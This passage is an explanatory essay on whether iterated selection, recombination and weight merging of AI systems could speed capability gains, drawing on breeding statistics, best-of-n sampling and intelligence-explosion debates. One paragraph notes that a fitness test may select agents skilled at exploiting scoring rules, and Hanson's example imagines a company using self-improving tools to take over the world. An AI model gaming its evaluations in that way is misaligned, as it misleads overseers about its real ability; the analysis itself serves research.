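# Selecting, recombining and merging AI systems as a route to rapid capability gains

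## The argument that selection and recombination could raise AI capability quickly

Selection and recombination are two ways of making better AI systems out of existing ones. Selection means testing several systems and keeping the ones that score best. Recombination means building a new system from parts of two or more parent systems. Plant and animal breeders have used both for centuries. The same procedure might raise capability much faster in software, because a program can be copied in moments and needs no time to mature.

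Suppose a company has a program that does the work of an AI researcher about as well as a person does. The company makes a thousand copies and changes each one slightly, for example by giving it different instructions or extra training on one kind of problem. The copies all work on the same research problems, and the company scores their results. It then combines the two best copies into a new program and repeats the process with a thousand altered copies of that program. If the new program is a better researcher than the two it was made from, it can also help design the next set of changes.

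A generation is one pass of varying, testing, selecting and possibly recombining systems. The fitness test is the measurement used to decide which systems to keep. The variants will often share a base model, the trained language model from which developers build specialists or agents. They may differ in their later training or in their scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that make a language model an agent. If two variants differ in their training, the company can combine them by weight merging, which computes one network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of several parent networks. The simplest method is to average them. If the variants differ in their scaffolds, the company can combine them by copying useful code from one agent to another.

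Parts of this procedure are already in use. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting the scaffold of an AI research agent. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites, graded those that ran on a set of research tasks, and kept the seven that beat the best version so far. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² used only selection. Each rewrite started from the current best agent, without combining it with another, and the underlying language models stayed the same.

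Combining models is also common, though usually without such a strict loop. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats AI models as a breeding population, in which merging corresponds to sexual reproduction and retraining a model on one parent's output to asexual reproduction. The population is large. By 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, hosted more than three million models, most of them descended from a few foundation models.

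### Superintelligence and takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. The study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* give his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses a more demanding definition, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The paper starts from human-level AI, which it defines as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

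Takeoff is the passage from the human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of notes, lists Bostrom's three speeds:

- a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also count a takeoff of weeks or months as fast, so one person who expects a fast takeoff may mean an afternoon and another may mean half a year. Bostrom's narrower definition suits a breeding loop better because it makes the length of a generation matter. If superintelligence is twenty generations away, generations of an hour give a fast takeoff that ends within a day. Generations of a month give a moderate takeoff of under two years, and generations of a year give a slow one.

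### The five premises

The argument that such a loop could raise capability quickly rests on five premises.

1. The variants differ in real ability.
2. A test can find the better ones.
3. The strengths of different systems can be joined in one.
4. The gains continue over many generations.
5. Each generation is quick and cheap, or becomes so.

If all five hold, the gains compound. A loop that improves an ability by 10% per generation multiplies it almost sevenfold in twenty generations, even if no one understands why the selected variants performed better.

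Real differences in ability are rarer than differences in score, because a program's answers vary from run to run and its score often changes with them. Selection depends on the spread in true ability among the candidates, which the standard deviation measures. If a thousand altered copies are all equally able, the top scorer is only the luckiest, and its descendants will score about average. Luck also affects which useful variants appear. When Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE² twice more under the same rules, one run kept two rewrites and the other kept four, compared with seven in the main run.

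Even if the variants differ, the fitness test may reward something other than research ability, such as skill at exploiting the scoring rules. The loop will still run smoothly, but it will select for the wrong trait, and further generations will make the problem worse. To guard against this, Srikanth and colleagues graded agents on data that the agents could not see while working, then tried the winners on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, which is fair evidence that this test selected for a real ability.

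Recombination differs from selection alone in assuming that the strengths of different agents can be combined in one agent. The potential gain is the gap between what the whole population can do and what its best member can do. If, for example, a hundred agents solve 80 of 100 problems between them and the best single agent solves 60, an agent with all their strengths would solve 20 more problems without any new discovery. *The View from Nowhere* (2026), a paper on populations of self-modifying agents, reports that earlier work had not systematically measured this gap.

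Whether developers can combine the strengths of several systems in one model depends on the method. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language-model specialists outperformed each of their parents, but training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs cancelled the advantage of having several parents. If strengths cannot be combined, the loop can still use selection alone, as AIDE² did. Developers can also use routing, which keeps several systems intact and sends each question to the one best suited to it. Routing provides much of the population's breadth, but it does not produce a single stronger parent for the next generation.

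The fourth premise matters most, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, improvement continues because people or a fixed program keep supplying new variants. In the stronger form, the improved systems supply the variants themselves and get better at doing so. Only the stronger form resembles an explosion, and there is little evidence for it so far. In the main AIDE² run, a fixed, human-engineered agent wrote the rewrites. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the agents the loop had discovered, it also produced improvements that passed the test, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did the job any better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes a large share of current gains to better engineering rather than to recursive improvement.

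Even the weaker form can fail. Easy improvements run out, and Gilestro found that lines of models can become impossible to merge once they have learned conflicting conventions. The result would then be a useful one-time improvement to the product, but not a takeoff.

Selection and recombination could also be fast and affordable, partly because AI systems are easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system can be copied without loss, including its memories, and that its owner can pause and restart it at will. The process can also start from a trained base model, which skips most of the evolutionary history that led to human intelligence. Bostrom roughly estimates that replaying that history on computers until it produced human-level intelligence would remain too expensive for about a century.

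Testing candidates is the expensive step. AIDE² averaged about one proposal every two hours, and grading the candidates cost far more than generating them. Its tasks could be scored automatically, but a test of whether an AI researcher can carry a long project through to a discovery could take as long as the project itself. Faster hardware would not shorten any part of that test spent waiting for events in the outside world. If generations stay slow or expensive, capability may still rise a long way, but over months or years, which would give rival developers time to catch up.

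### Where the argument comes from

Long before these experiments, the statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about machines that improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

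Good's machine designs better successors, which requires understanding what to change. Selection requires less understanding, because most changes can be useless as long as the test identifies the few that help. In the AIDE² run, 92 of the 99 rewrites did not help. But a loop that relies less on insight needs a better test and more trials. The example of the thousand AI researchers combines the two ideas, since selection starts the process and Good's argument then applies to the extent that the winners become good designers.

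*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world". He pointed to a real team that had come close to trying this. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools could help to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group publicly demonstrated the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team of AIs might face the same limit.

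Yudkowsky answered that the important factor is how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, but an AI that improves its own thinking has no such fixed part. The selection argument adds another reply to Hanson, since a single project can produce many small insights by running a thousand variants in one data centre. This reply is only partial, because copies of one base model may well share blind spots that a real community would not.

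In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later framed the disagreement as a question about returns, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to improve itself. Low returns would make the process fizzle out. Middling returns would give steady growth like the world economy's, which Yudkowsky took to be roughly Hanson's view, and high returns would give Good's intelligence explosion.

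The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that getting from human-level AI to something beyond it requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers considers artificial evolution and machine learning extendible, since developers can both improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

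A loop of selection and recombination is a form of artificial evolution, so it passes for the same reasons. Developers can run more generations and improve how the loop varies, tests and merges candidates. Some current systems try to automate improvements to the loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that improve their performance on tasks and also modify the process by which they improve.

A method can be extendible and still have a limit. Chalmers's argument for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He grants that the thesis may fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain,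 then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, each generation would still improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The seven accepted rewrites in a single AIDE² run are far too few to distinguish this pattern from steady compounding.

Chalmers also notes that the answer depends on how intelligence is measured. Growth that looks explosive on one scale can look modest on a logarithmic one, so a rising score means little unless we know what the extra points allow a system to do.

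### Other proposed routes to superintelligence

Bostrom's book considers five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues, who begin from human-level AI, name four: scaling, new paradigms in AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) likewise counts four pathways on which the literature converges. Selection and recombination do not appear as a separate entry on these lists, because they can operate inside several of the routes. The main alternatives to a breeding loop are these:

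- Scaling adds computing power, data and model size to methods that already work.
- Automated AI research puts AI systems to work on designing and training their successors, with or without a population to select from.
- Brain emulation scans a human brain in great detail and runs a model of it on a computer, after which its operators could copy the emulated mind and select among the copies.
- Biological enhancement raises human intelligence by genetic, medical or other means, at a pace that, for genetic methods, depends on how long children take to grow up.

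These routes can run side by side, and scaling is already moving fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of roughly 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, then round down. A breeding loop therefore speeds up progress only if a year of selecting and merging adds more capability than the next, larger base model would have brought anyway.

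## How much can be gained by picking the best of many systems

Simple statistics gives the size of the gain from selection, which depends on how many candidates there are, how widely their true ability varies and how closely the test used to choose among them tracks that ability.

### The best of n candidates

If the candidates' true abilities follow a normal distribution, the better of two candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for up to 200 candidates. For larger groups of n candidates, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for n up to 100 million. The last column below applies these results to candidates that solve 60% of a set of problems on average, with a standard deviation of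 two percentage points.

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Problems the best one solves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 69.7% |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million requires a thousand times as many candidates and adds about three percentage points. The returns diminish because the bell curve thins out quickly. The share of candidates more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of n candidates sits near the level that only one in n reaches, so n × e^(−x²/2) is about 1, and x is about √(2 ln n). This approximation is somewhat too high (it gives 3.72 for a thousand candidates), but it captures how slowly x grows with n. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* explains the same pattern without the algebra. After 10 draws,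 the next one has about a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record. After 1,000 draws, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and the new record usually beats the old one by less.

The gains differ for other distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a classical theorem under which the behaviour of the maximum depends on the distribution's upper tail. If a few changes to a system produce enormous improvements, the tail is heavy and a large search gains much more than the table shows. If ability has a firm upper limit, extra candidates add almost nothing once the best ones are close to it.

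### Where the differences come from

A thousand exact copies of a program have the same true ability, so the standard deviation of that ability is zero. The expected gain from selecting among them is 3.24 × 0 = 0, even if luck makes their scores differ widely.

Developers therefore have to create the variation. They can train several networks from different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They can also train on different data, change the prompts, or edit the scaffold or the parameters directly. Changing a prompt takes almost no compute, while trying a new seed for a large model requires a full training run.

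Systems developed separately may also differ less than expected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two small language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems.

The table also measures gains relative to the average candidate, which may be worse than the parent it came from. Most random edits to a working program make it worse. If a batch of edits lowers ability by one standard deviation on average, the best of ten will average only 0.54 standard deviations above the parent, and the better of two will usually be below it. A loop can limit the damage by keeping the parent whenever no variant beats it, as AIDE² did.

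### Imperfect tests and the breeder's equation

No test measures ability perfectly. When scores and true ability are both normally distributed, the expected gain in true ability is

gain = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between test score and true ability, and σ is the standard deviation of true ability. The selection intensity, i, is how far the selected candidates' average score exceeds the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of the score. If only the top scorer is selected, i is the figure in the table. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.7, the gain is 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08 standard deviations of true ability.

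Animal and plant breeders know this result as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter by Walsh and Lynch, defines the selection differential, S, as the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population average on the measured trait. The response, R, is the amount by which their offspring exceed that average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on to their offspring. When breeders select on the trait itself, the correlation between the measurement and an animal's breeding value (the part it passes on) is h, so h corresponds to r.

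In the example, h² is 0.7², or 0.49. Noise makes the scores spread more widely than true ability, so the top score of ten is 2.20 ability standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by 0.49 gives the same true gain of 1.08. The rest of the winner's apparent lead, about half, was luck that its descendants will not inherit.

Breeders can raise the correlation by measuring each candidate several times. Whether this helps more than testing more candidates depends on how noisy a single measurement is. Suppose a developer can do 40 test runs, and all the error in the test is random. With a correlation of 0.7 per run, testing 40 candidates once gains 1.51 standard deviations, and testing 20 candidates twice gains the same. With a correlation of only 0.3 per run, testing 40 candidates once gains 0.65, while testing 10 candidates four times gains 0.82. Repetition reduces only random error,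 so it doesn't correct a test that consistently rewards the wrong skill.

Making the test more accurate also helps more when there are many candidates. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 1 adds 0.25 standard deviations to the gain with three candidates and 0.86 with 300.

*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* divides the gain from selection by the length of a breeding cycle to get progress per year. By this measure, a quick, rough test of AI systems can be better than a slow, accurate one. If each new generation varies as much as the last, a one-day test with a correlation of 0.4 yields 3.5 times as much gain per week as a one-week test with a correlation of 0.8.

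### Five generations of selection

That condition makes a large difference over several generations. Suppose that variants are on average as able as their parent, and that a developer makes ten, keeps the top scorer on a test with a correlation of 0.7, makes ten variants of the winner, and repeats this for five generations.

Each generation adds 1.08 standard deviations if it has the full original variation. If the variance halves each generation, the standard deviation and the gain both fall to 71% of their previous values each time.

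| Generation | Total gain, variation fully renewed | Total gain, variance halved each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4.31 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 5.39 | 3.03 |

The gain has no limit in this model if variation is fully renewed each generation, but it can never exceed about 3.7 standard deviations if the variance halves each generation. Even that limit is too high because it assumes the test's correlation stays at 0.7. The correlation would fall as candidates became more alike, because the same amount of noise would hide more of the difference between them. If the noise stays constant, the total gain is about 2.3 standard deviations after five generations and can never exceed about 2.4.

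Repeated selection still beats a single large round. The five generations gain 5.4 standard deviations using 50 candidates in all, while testing 50 variants of the original system at once would gain only 1.57. Matching the 5.4 in one round would take about 90 trillion candidates. Most of the gain from a breeding loop therefore comes from building each generation on the last, which works only as long as new variation keeps arriving.

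In biology, selection reduces genetic variation. Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, gives the formula for this loss, which geneticists call the Bulmer effect. If a breeder keeps the top tenth of a population on a measurement that has a correlation of 0.7 with genetic value, the chosen animals have about 59% of the whole population's genetic variance. Sexual reproduction restores some of it by reshuffling the parents' genes, but cloning does not. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that selection among clones can match or beat selection in a sexual population for one generation, but then quickly exhausts the variation, which only mutation can renew.

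A loop that keeps a single winner resembles selection among clones, because every difference in the next generation has to come from new changes, such as AIDE²'s rewrites. Variation is then renewed only if the rewriting agent can keep finding changes as useful as the earlier ones.

The gain in ability also depends on how much a model's variants differ. If their scores on a hard benchmark have a standard deviation of one percentage point, a gain of 5.4 standard deviations is 5.4 points. Five generations would transform a system only if its variants differed a lot to begin with.

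### Choosing among a language model's answers

Developers already select on a large scale among the outputs of a single model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model answers the same question n times and the developer submits one of the answers. The answers differ because the model chooses its words randomly. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) splits success into two conditions: at least one answer must be right, and the selection method must rank a right answer highest.

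With a reliable verifier, a program or dataset that can mark an answer right or wrong, developers can pick out a right answer whenever the n answers include one. The success rate then equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the n answers is right. Without a verifier, developers rely on weaker methods, such as taking the most common answer or asking another language model to judge.

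In Iyengar's analysis of publicly released answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem on 27% of its attempts. With enough attempts, it solved 98% of the problems at least once, but when the most common answer was chosen, accuracy leveled off near 43%. Ten attempts solved only 61% of the problems, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96%.

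*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap on 441 hard geometry problems. A single answer was right 24% of the time. Going from 8 answers to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%, but the share for which the selection method picked a correct answer stayed at 38%.

Iyengar derives a formula that explains such plateaus. Suppose a model solves a problem on 27% of attempts, and an imperfect checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 77% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they cannot raise the success rate above that. If the model solves a problem on only 1% of attempts, the limit with the same checker is about 8%, because nearly all the accepted answers are wrong. The limit is lowest on problems the model rarely solves, where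 a large search would otherwise help most.

Adding more judges may not help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a subset of the same collection, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

More attempts can even make the result worse. Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. In a small sample, the higher average usually wins. In a large one, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer. For normally distributed scores, the crossover comes at roughly

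n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, the crossover is at about 23 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, the crossover is at about 270,000. The formula r × i × σ misses this effect because under it a higher score always predicts higher ability, even among the most extreme scores. A breeding loop with thousands of candidates relies on those extreme scores.

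A good checker can reduce the amount of text a system must generate to select an answer. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier model with 8 billion parameters scored two candidate answers and asked for more only if it judged both wrong. Paired with Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, it reached 77% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 75% of the text that majority voting needed. The researchers had trained the verifier on a smaller model's answers, so a system can sometimes judge a more capable system's work.

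Unlike a breeding loop, best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the next question starts from the same 27%. The gains accumulate only if developers use the selected answers to change the system, for example by training it on them.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so repeated selection can work in principle, even from a very poor starting point. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the process on computers.

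Shulman and Bostrom assumed that most of the computation would go into running the brains of all the animals that evolution tested. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and other animals bring the number to perhaps 10²⁵. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and detailed models need millions of times more. They calculated that a computer would need to sustain between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS to run a billion years of evolution in one year. (Their stated inputs give a lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, so even a century of progress would not close the gap.

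Computing power for AI has since grown faster, because companies are also spending much more on it. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and investment combine to about a 3.75-fold gain per year, which would cover fifteen orders of magnitude in about 26 years. But investment would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold over that time, so the faster trend does not make replaying evolution feasible.

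A deliberate search could be far more efficient than evolution, where much of the selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no good way to tell which. They doubted that the savings would be enough.

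The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra later estimated that animal brains performed a total of about 10⁴¹ operations over evolutionary history. That falls within Shulman and Bostrom's range, which comes to 10³⁸ to 10⁵² operations over a full year. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that simulating the neurons would not be enough, because the animals also need an environment. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem and thought that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature.

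Evolution may also have been extraordinarily lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. Intelligence may evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did, which is an observation selection effect. If intelligence is that rare, repeating Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce it, and succeeding would take many orders of magnitude more resources.

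Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist, which strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Your existence is then little evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and you have to rely on other evidence.

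Some of that evidence is encouraging, because octopuses, crows and elephants developed memory and tool use separately from the human line. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, so evolution could get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal more than once. Statistical models of evolutionary timing also suggest that at most one extremely improbable step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from chimpanzees'. But nervous systems like these may have evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it.

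A loop that starts from a trained base model avoids most of this computation and uncertainty, because gradient training has already done what evolution did by trial and error.

### Selection compared with gradient training

A gradient measures how a small change to each parameter in a network would affect the error. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing it, finds all these values together, using about as much compute as running the network a few times. A single training step can therefore adjust billions of parameters, each in a direction that should reduce the error.

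A test result contains little information. A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit per trial. Choosing the best of ten candidates takes ten trials and gives at most 3.3 bits. AIDE² kept seven of its 99 rewrites, and those choices amount to about 34 bits. This was enough to improve the agent only because the rewrites came from a language model that already knew a great deal about programming, so they were far from random.

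The table of expected maxima can be used to show that blind selection improves a network far less than gradient descent does. In a network with a billion parameters, a small random change to all of them points almost at right angles to the most useful direction, because there are so many dimensions. Finding the best of 1,000 such changes requires 1,000 tests, and on average that change achieves only about one ten-thousandth of the improvement from a gradient step of the same size (3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 draws, divided by the square root of a billion).

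Backpropagation needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and many useful tests, such as whether a program runs, don't provide one. Language models are usually trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make successful answers more likely, but each trial may still provide only a single pass or fail. Ordinary code has no gradient, so developers have to improve a scaffold by proposing changes and testing them.

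Blind search has also worked better on large networks than the calculation suggests. Evolution strategies make many randomly altered copies of a network, score them, and shift the original's parameters towards the changes that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune language models, adjusting all of their billions of parameters without backpropagation. They describe this as the first success at that scale and as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Most researchers had believed the approach could not work on models that large.

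A possible explanation is that fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of the necessary skills, so improvement depends on far fewer than a billion independent directions. Evolution strategies also waste less information than keeping a single winner, because every candidate's score affects the next network, which is a weighted combination of many candidates' changes.

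## What recombination adds to selection

A loop that keeps one winner per generation discards every useful change in the other candidates. Recombination can save some of those changes by combining them in one descendant.

### The Fisher–Muller effect

Suppose 1,000 bacteria reproduce by dividing, so that each new cell is a copy of its parent apart from rare mutations. One cell acquires a mutation that lets it digest a new food, and another acquires one that protects it from a toxin. Each mutation makes its carriers reproduce 10% faster. Both lineages spread until few ordinary cells remain, and then they compete with each other. Because they are equally fit, one eventually dies out by chance, and its mutation is lost. The population can then have both mutations only if the lost one arises again in the surviving lineage. If it occurs once in a million births, this will take about 1,000 generations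 in a population of 1,000.

If the cells could mate, a carrier of A could have offspring with a carrier of B. If each gene were equally likely to come from either parent, a quarter of the offspring would have both mutations. These would reproduce 21% faster than the original cells and soon displace all the others. Geneticists call this advantage the Fisher–Muller effect, after Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller, who described it in the early 1930s.

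Recombination saves time because improvements can arise in different lineages at once. Three rounds of crossing can combine eight improvements from eight lineages. The share of offspring that inherit all the improvements from both parents is 1 in 4 in the first round, 1 in 16 in the second and 1 in 256 in the third. A breeder would need hundreds of offspring in the third round, but a lineage without recombination would have to acquire all eight improvements one after another.

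The benefit also depends on population size, because a small population seldom contains two useful mutations at once. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen and Kessler simulated bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings. Larger populations evolved faster, and with recombination this speed-up began at much smaller sizes. Populations of intermediate size could therefore gain much from recombination.

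### The dispute over a speed limit

Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that natural selection is very slow even with recombination. He measured selection in bits, where one bit eliminates half the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one in eight, which is three bits. He estimated that selection in mammals provides about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

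This limit came from earlier work by the biologist Motoo Kimura and by Robert Worden. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species in which each pair has n offspring on average.

Yudkowsky also calculated how much useful DNA a mammal could maintain. Copying errors keep introducing harmful mutations, and selection has to remove them as fast as they appear. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death, so mild and severe mutations each cause one death in the end. With one bit of selection per generation and one error per 100 million DNA bases copied, he concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million useful bases, or 25 megabytes.

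The physicist David MacKay published a very different result in 1999. In his model, each position in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives.

If a genome has 10,000 positions, each good or bad at random, the average individual has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the less fit half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 positions. Fitness is simply the number of good positions, so the survivors' children also average 5,040. Selection has narrowed the spread, but recombination brings the standard deviation back to about 41, so the next round of selection adds another 33 positions. In a large enough population, nearly every position would be good after about 250 generations.

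Without recombination, the first round gains the same 40 positions, but the survivors can only copy themselves. A population of 1,000 would soon consist of copies of its best founder, which has about 5,160 good positions. After that, progress depends on new mutations, which in MacKay's model add at most about one good position per generation, so the remaining 4,800 or so would take at least that many generations.

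With recombination, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the genome's size. Worden calculates that for a genome of 100 million bits, roughly the size of the human genome, MacKay's result would allow a gain of 10,000 bits per generation instead of about one.

MacKay and Worden disagree partly because they measure bits differently. MacKay counted good positions. Worden counts how far selection narrows the range of traits in a species, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. On a similar measure for genes, the first gain of 40 good positions in the example is worth only about half a bit, because it raises each position from 50% good to 50.4% good. But a population in which all 10,000 positions are good has gained 5,000 bits on MacKay's measure and 10,000 on the other. Getting there in 250 generations takes an average of 20 or 40 bits per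 generation. Both are far more than one, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Yudkowsky tested his argument with a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived. The results did not match his calculation, and he advised readers not to cite it. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where he was writing, explains the probable flaw. Removing a mutation may require a death, but the same death can remove many other mutations. If individuals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, chance gives some of them about 100 more and others about 100 fewer. Eliminating the worse half lowers the average by about 80. Recombination then recreates the spread, so selection can lower the average again in the next generation. Under these assumptions, halving the error rate quadruples the amount of useful DNA a species can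 maintain, rather than doubling it as Yudkowsky calculated.

Worden replies that MacKay's additive model is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. A protein works only if its whole sequence folds correctly, and a chain of chemical reactions needs all its enzymes. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because one part that fails completely reduces the total to zero.

Multiplying the fitness effects of the parts does not by itself restore the speed limit. If each bad part reduces fitness by 1%, the individuals with the fewest bad parts are still the fittest, and removing the less fit half has the same effect as in MacKay's model. Worden's objection holds when one bad part ruins everything else, or when a part is useful only in combination with others.

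Worden's own example depends on the same point. He imagines a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design information and evolves in ten stages, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right variant, which takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden can think of no way for recombination to make a variant spread faster. But recombination lets all ten changes spread at the same time if they are useful independently, so his figure is right only if each change is useful only once the previous one is in place.

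Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size and C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much individuals differ in reproductive success. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Kimura's and Worden's limits do not include N, so the general limit can be thousands of times higher in a population of thousands. A population can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection on a single gene may yield just one bit per unit of cost, as in the older limits, because most of the cost goes into making the gene spread faster rather than making it more likely to eventually take over the population.

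In simulations with 10,000 genes, Hledík and colleagues found that populations without recombination maintained less information than populations with it for any given amount of selection. They also cite a proof by Chris Watkins that the maximum information a population without recombination can maintain grows only with the logarithm of its size, so going from a thousand individuals to a million only doubles it.

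Selection is therefore not always limited to one bit per generation, although real evolution may often be that slow. Under the new limit, selection could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some of the selection was probably strong, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

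### When good parents have worse offspring

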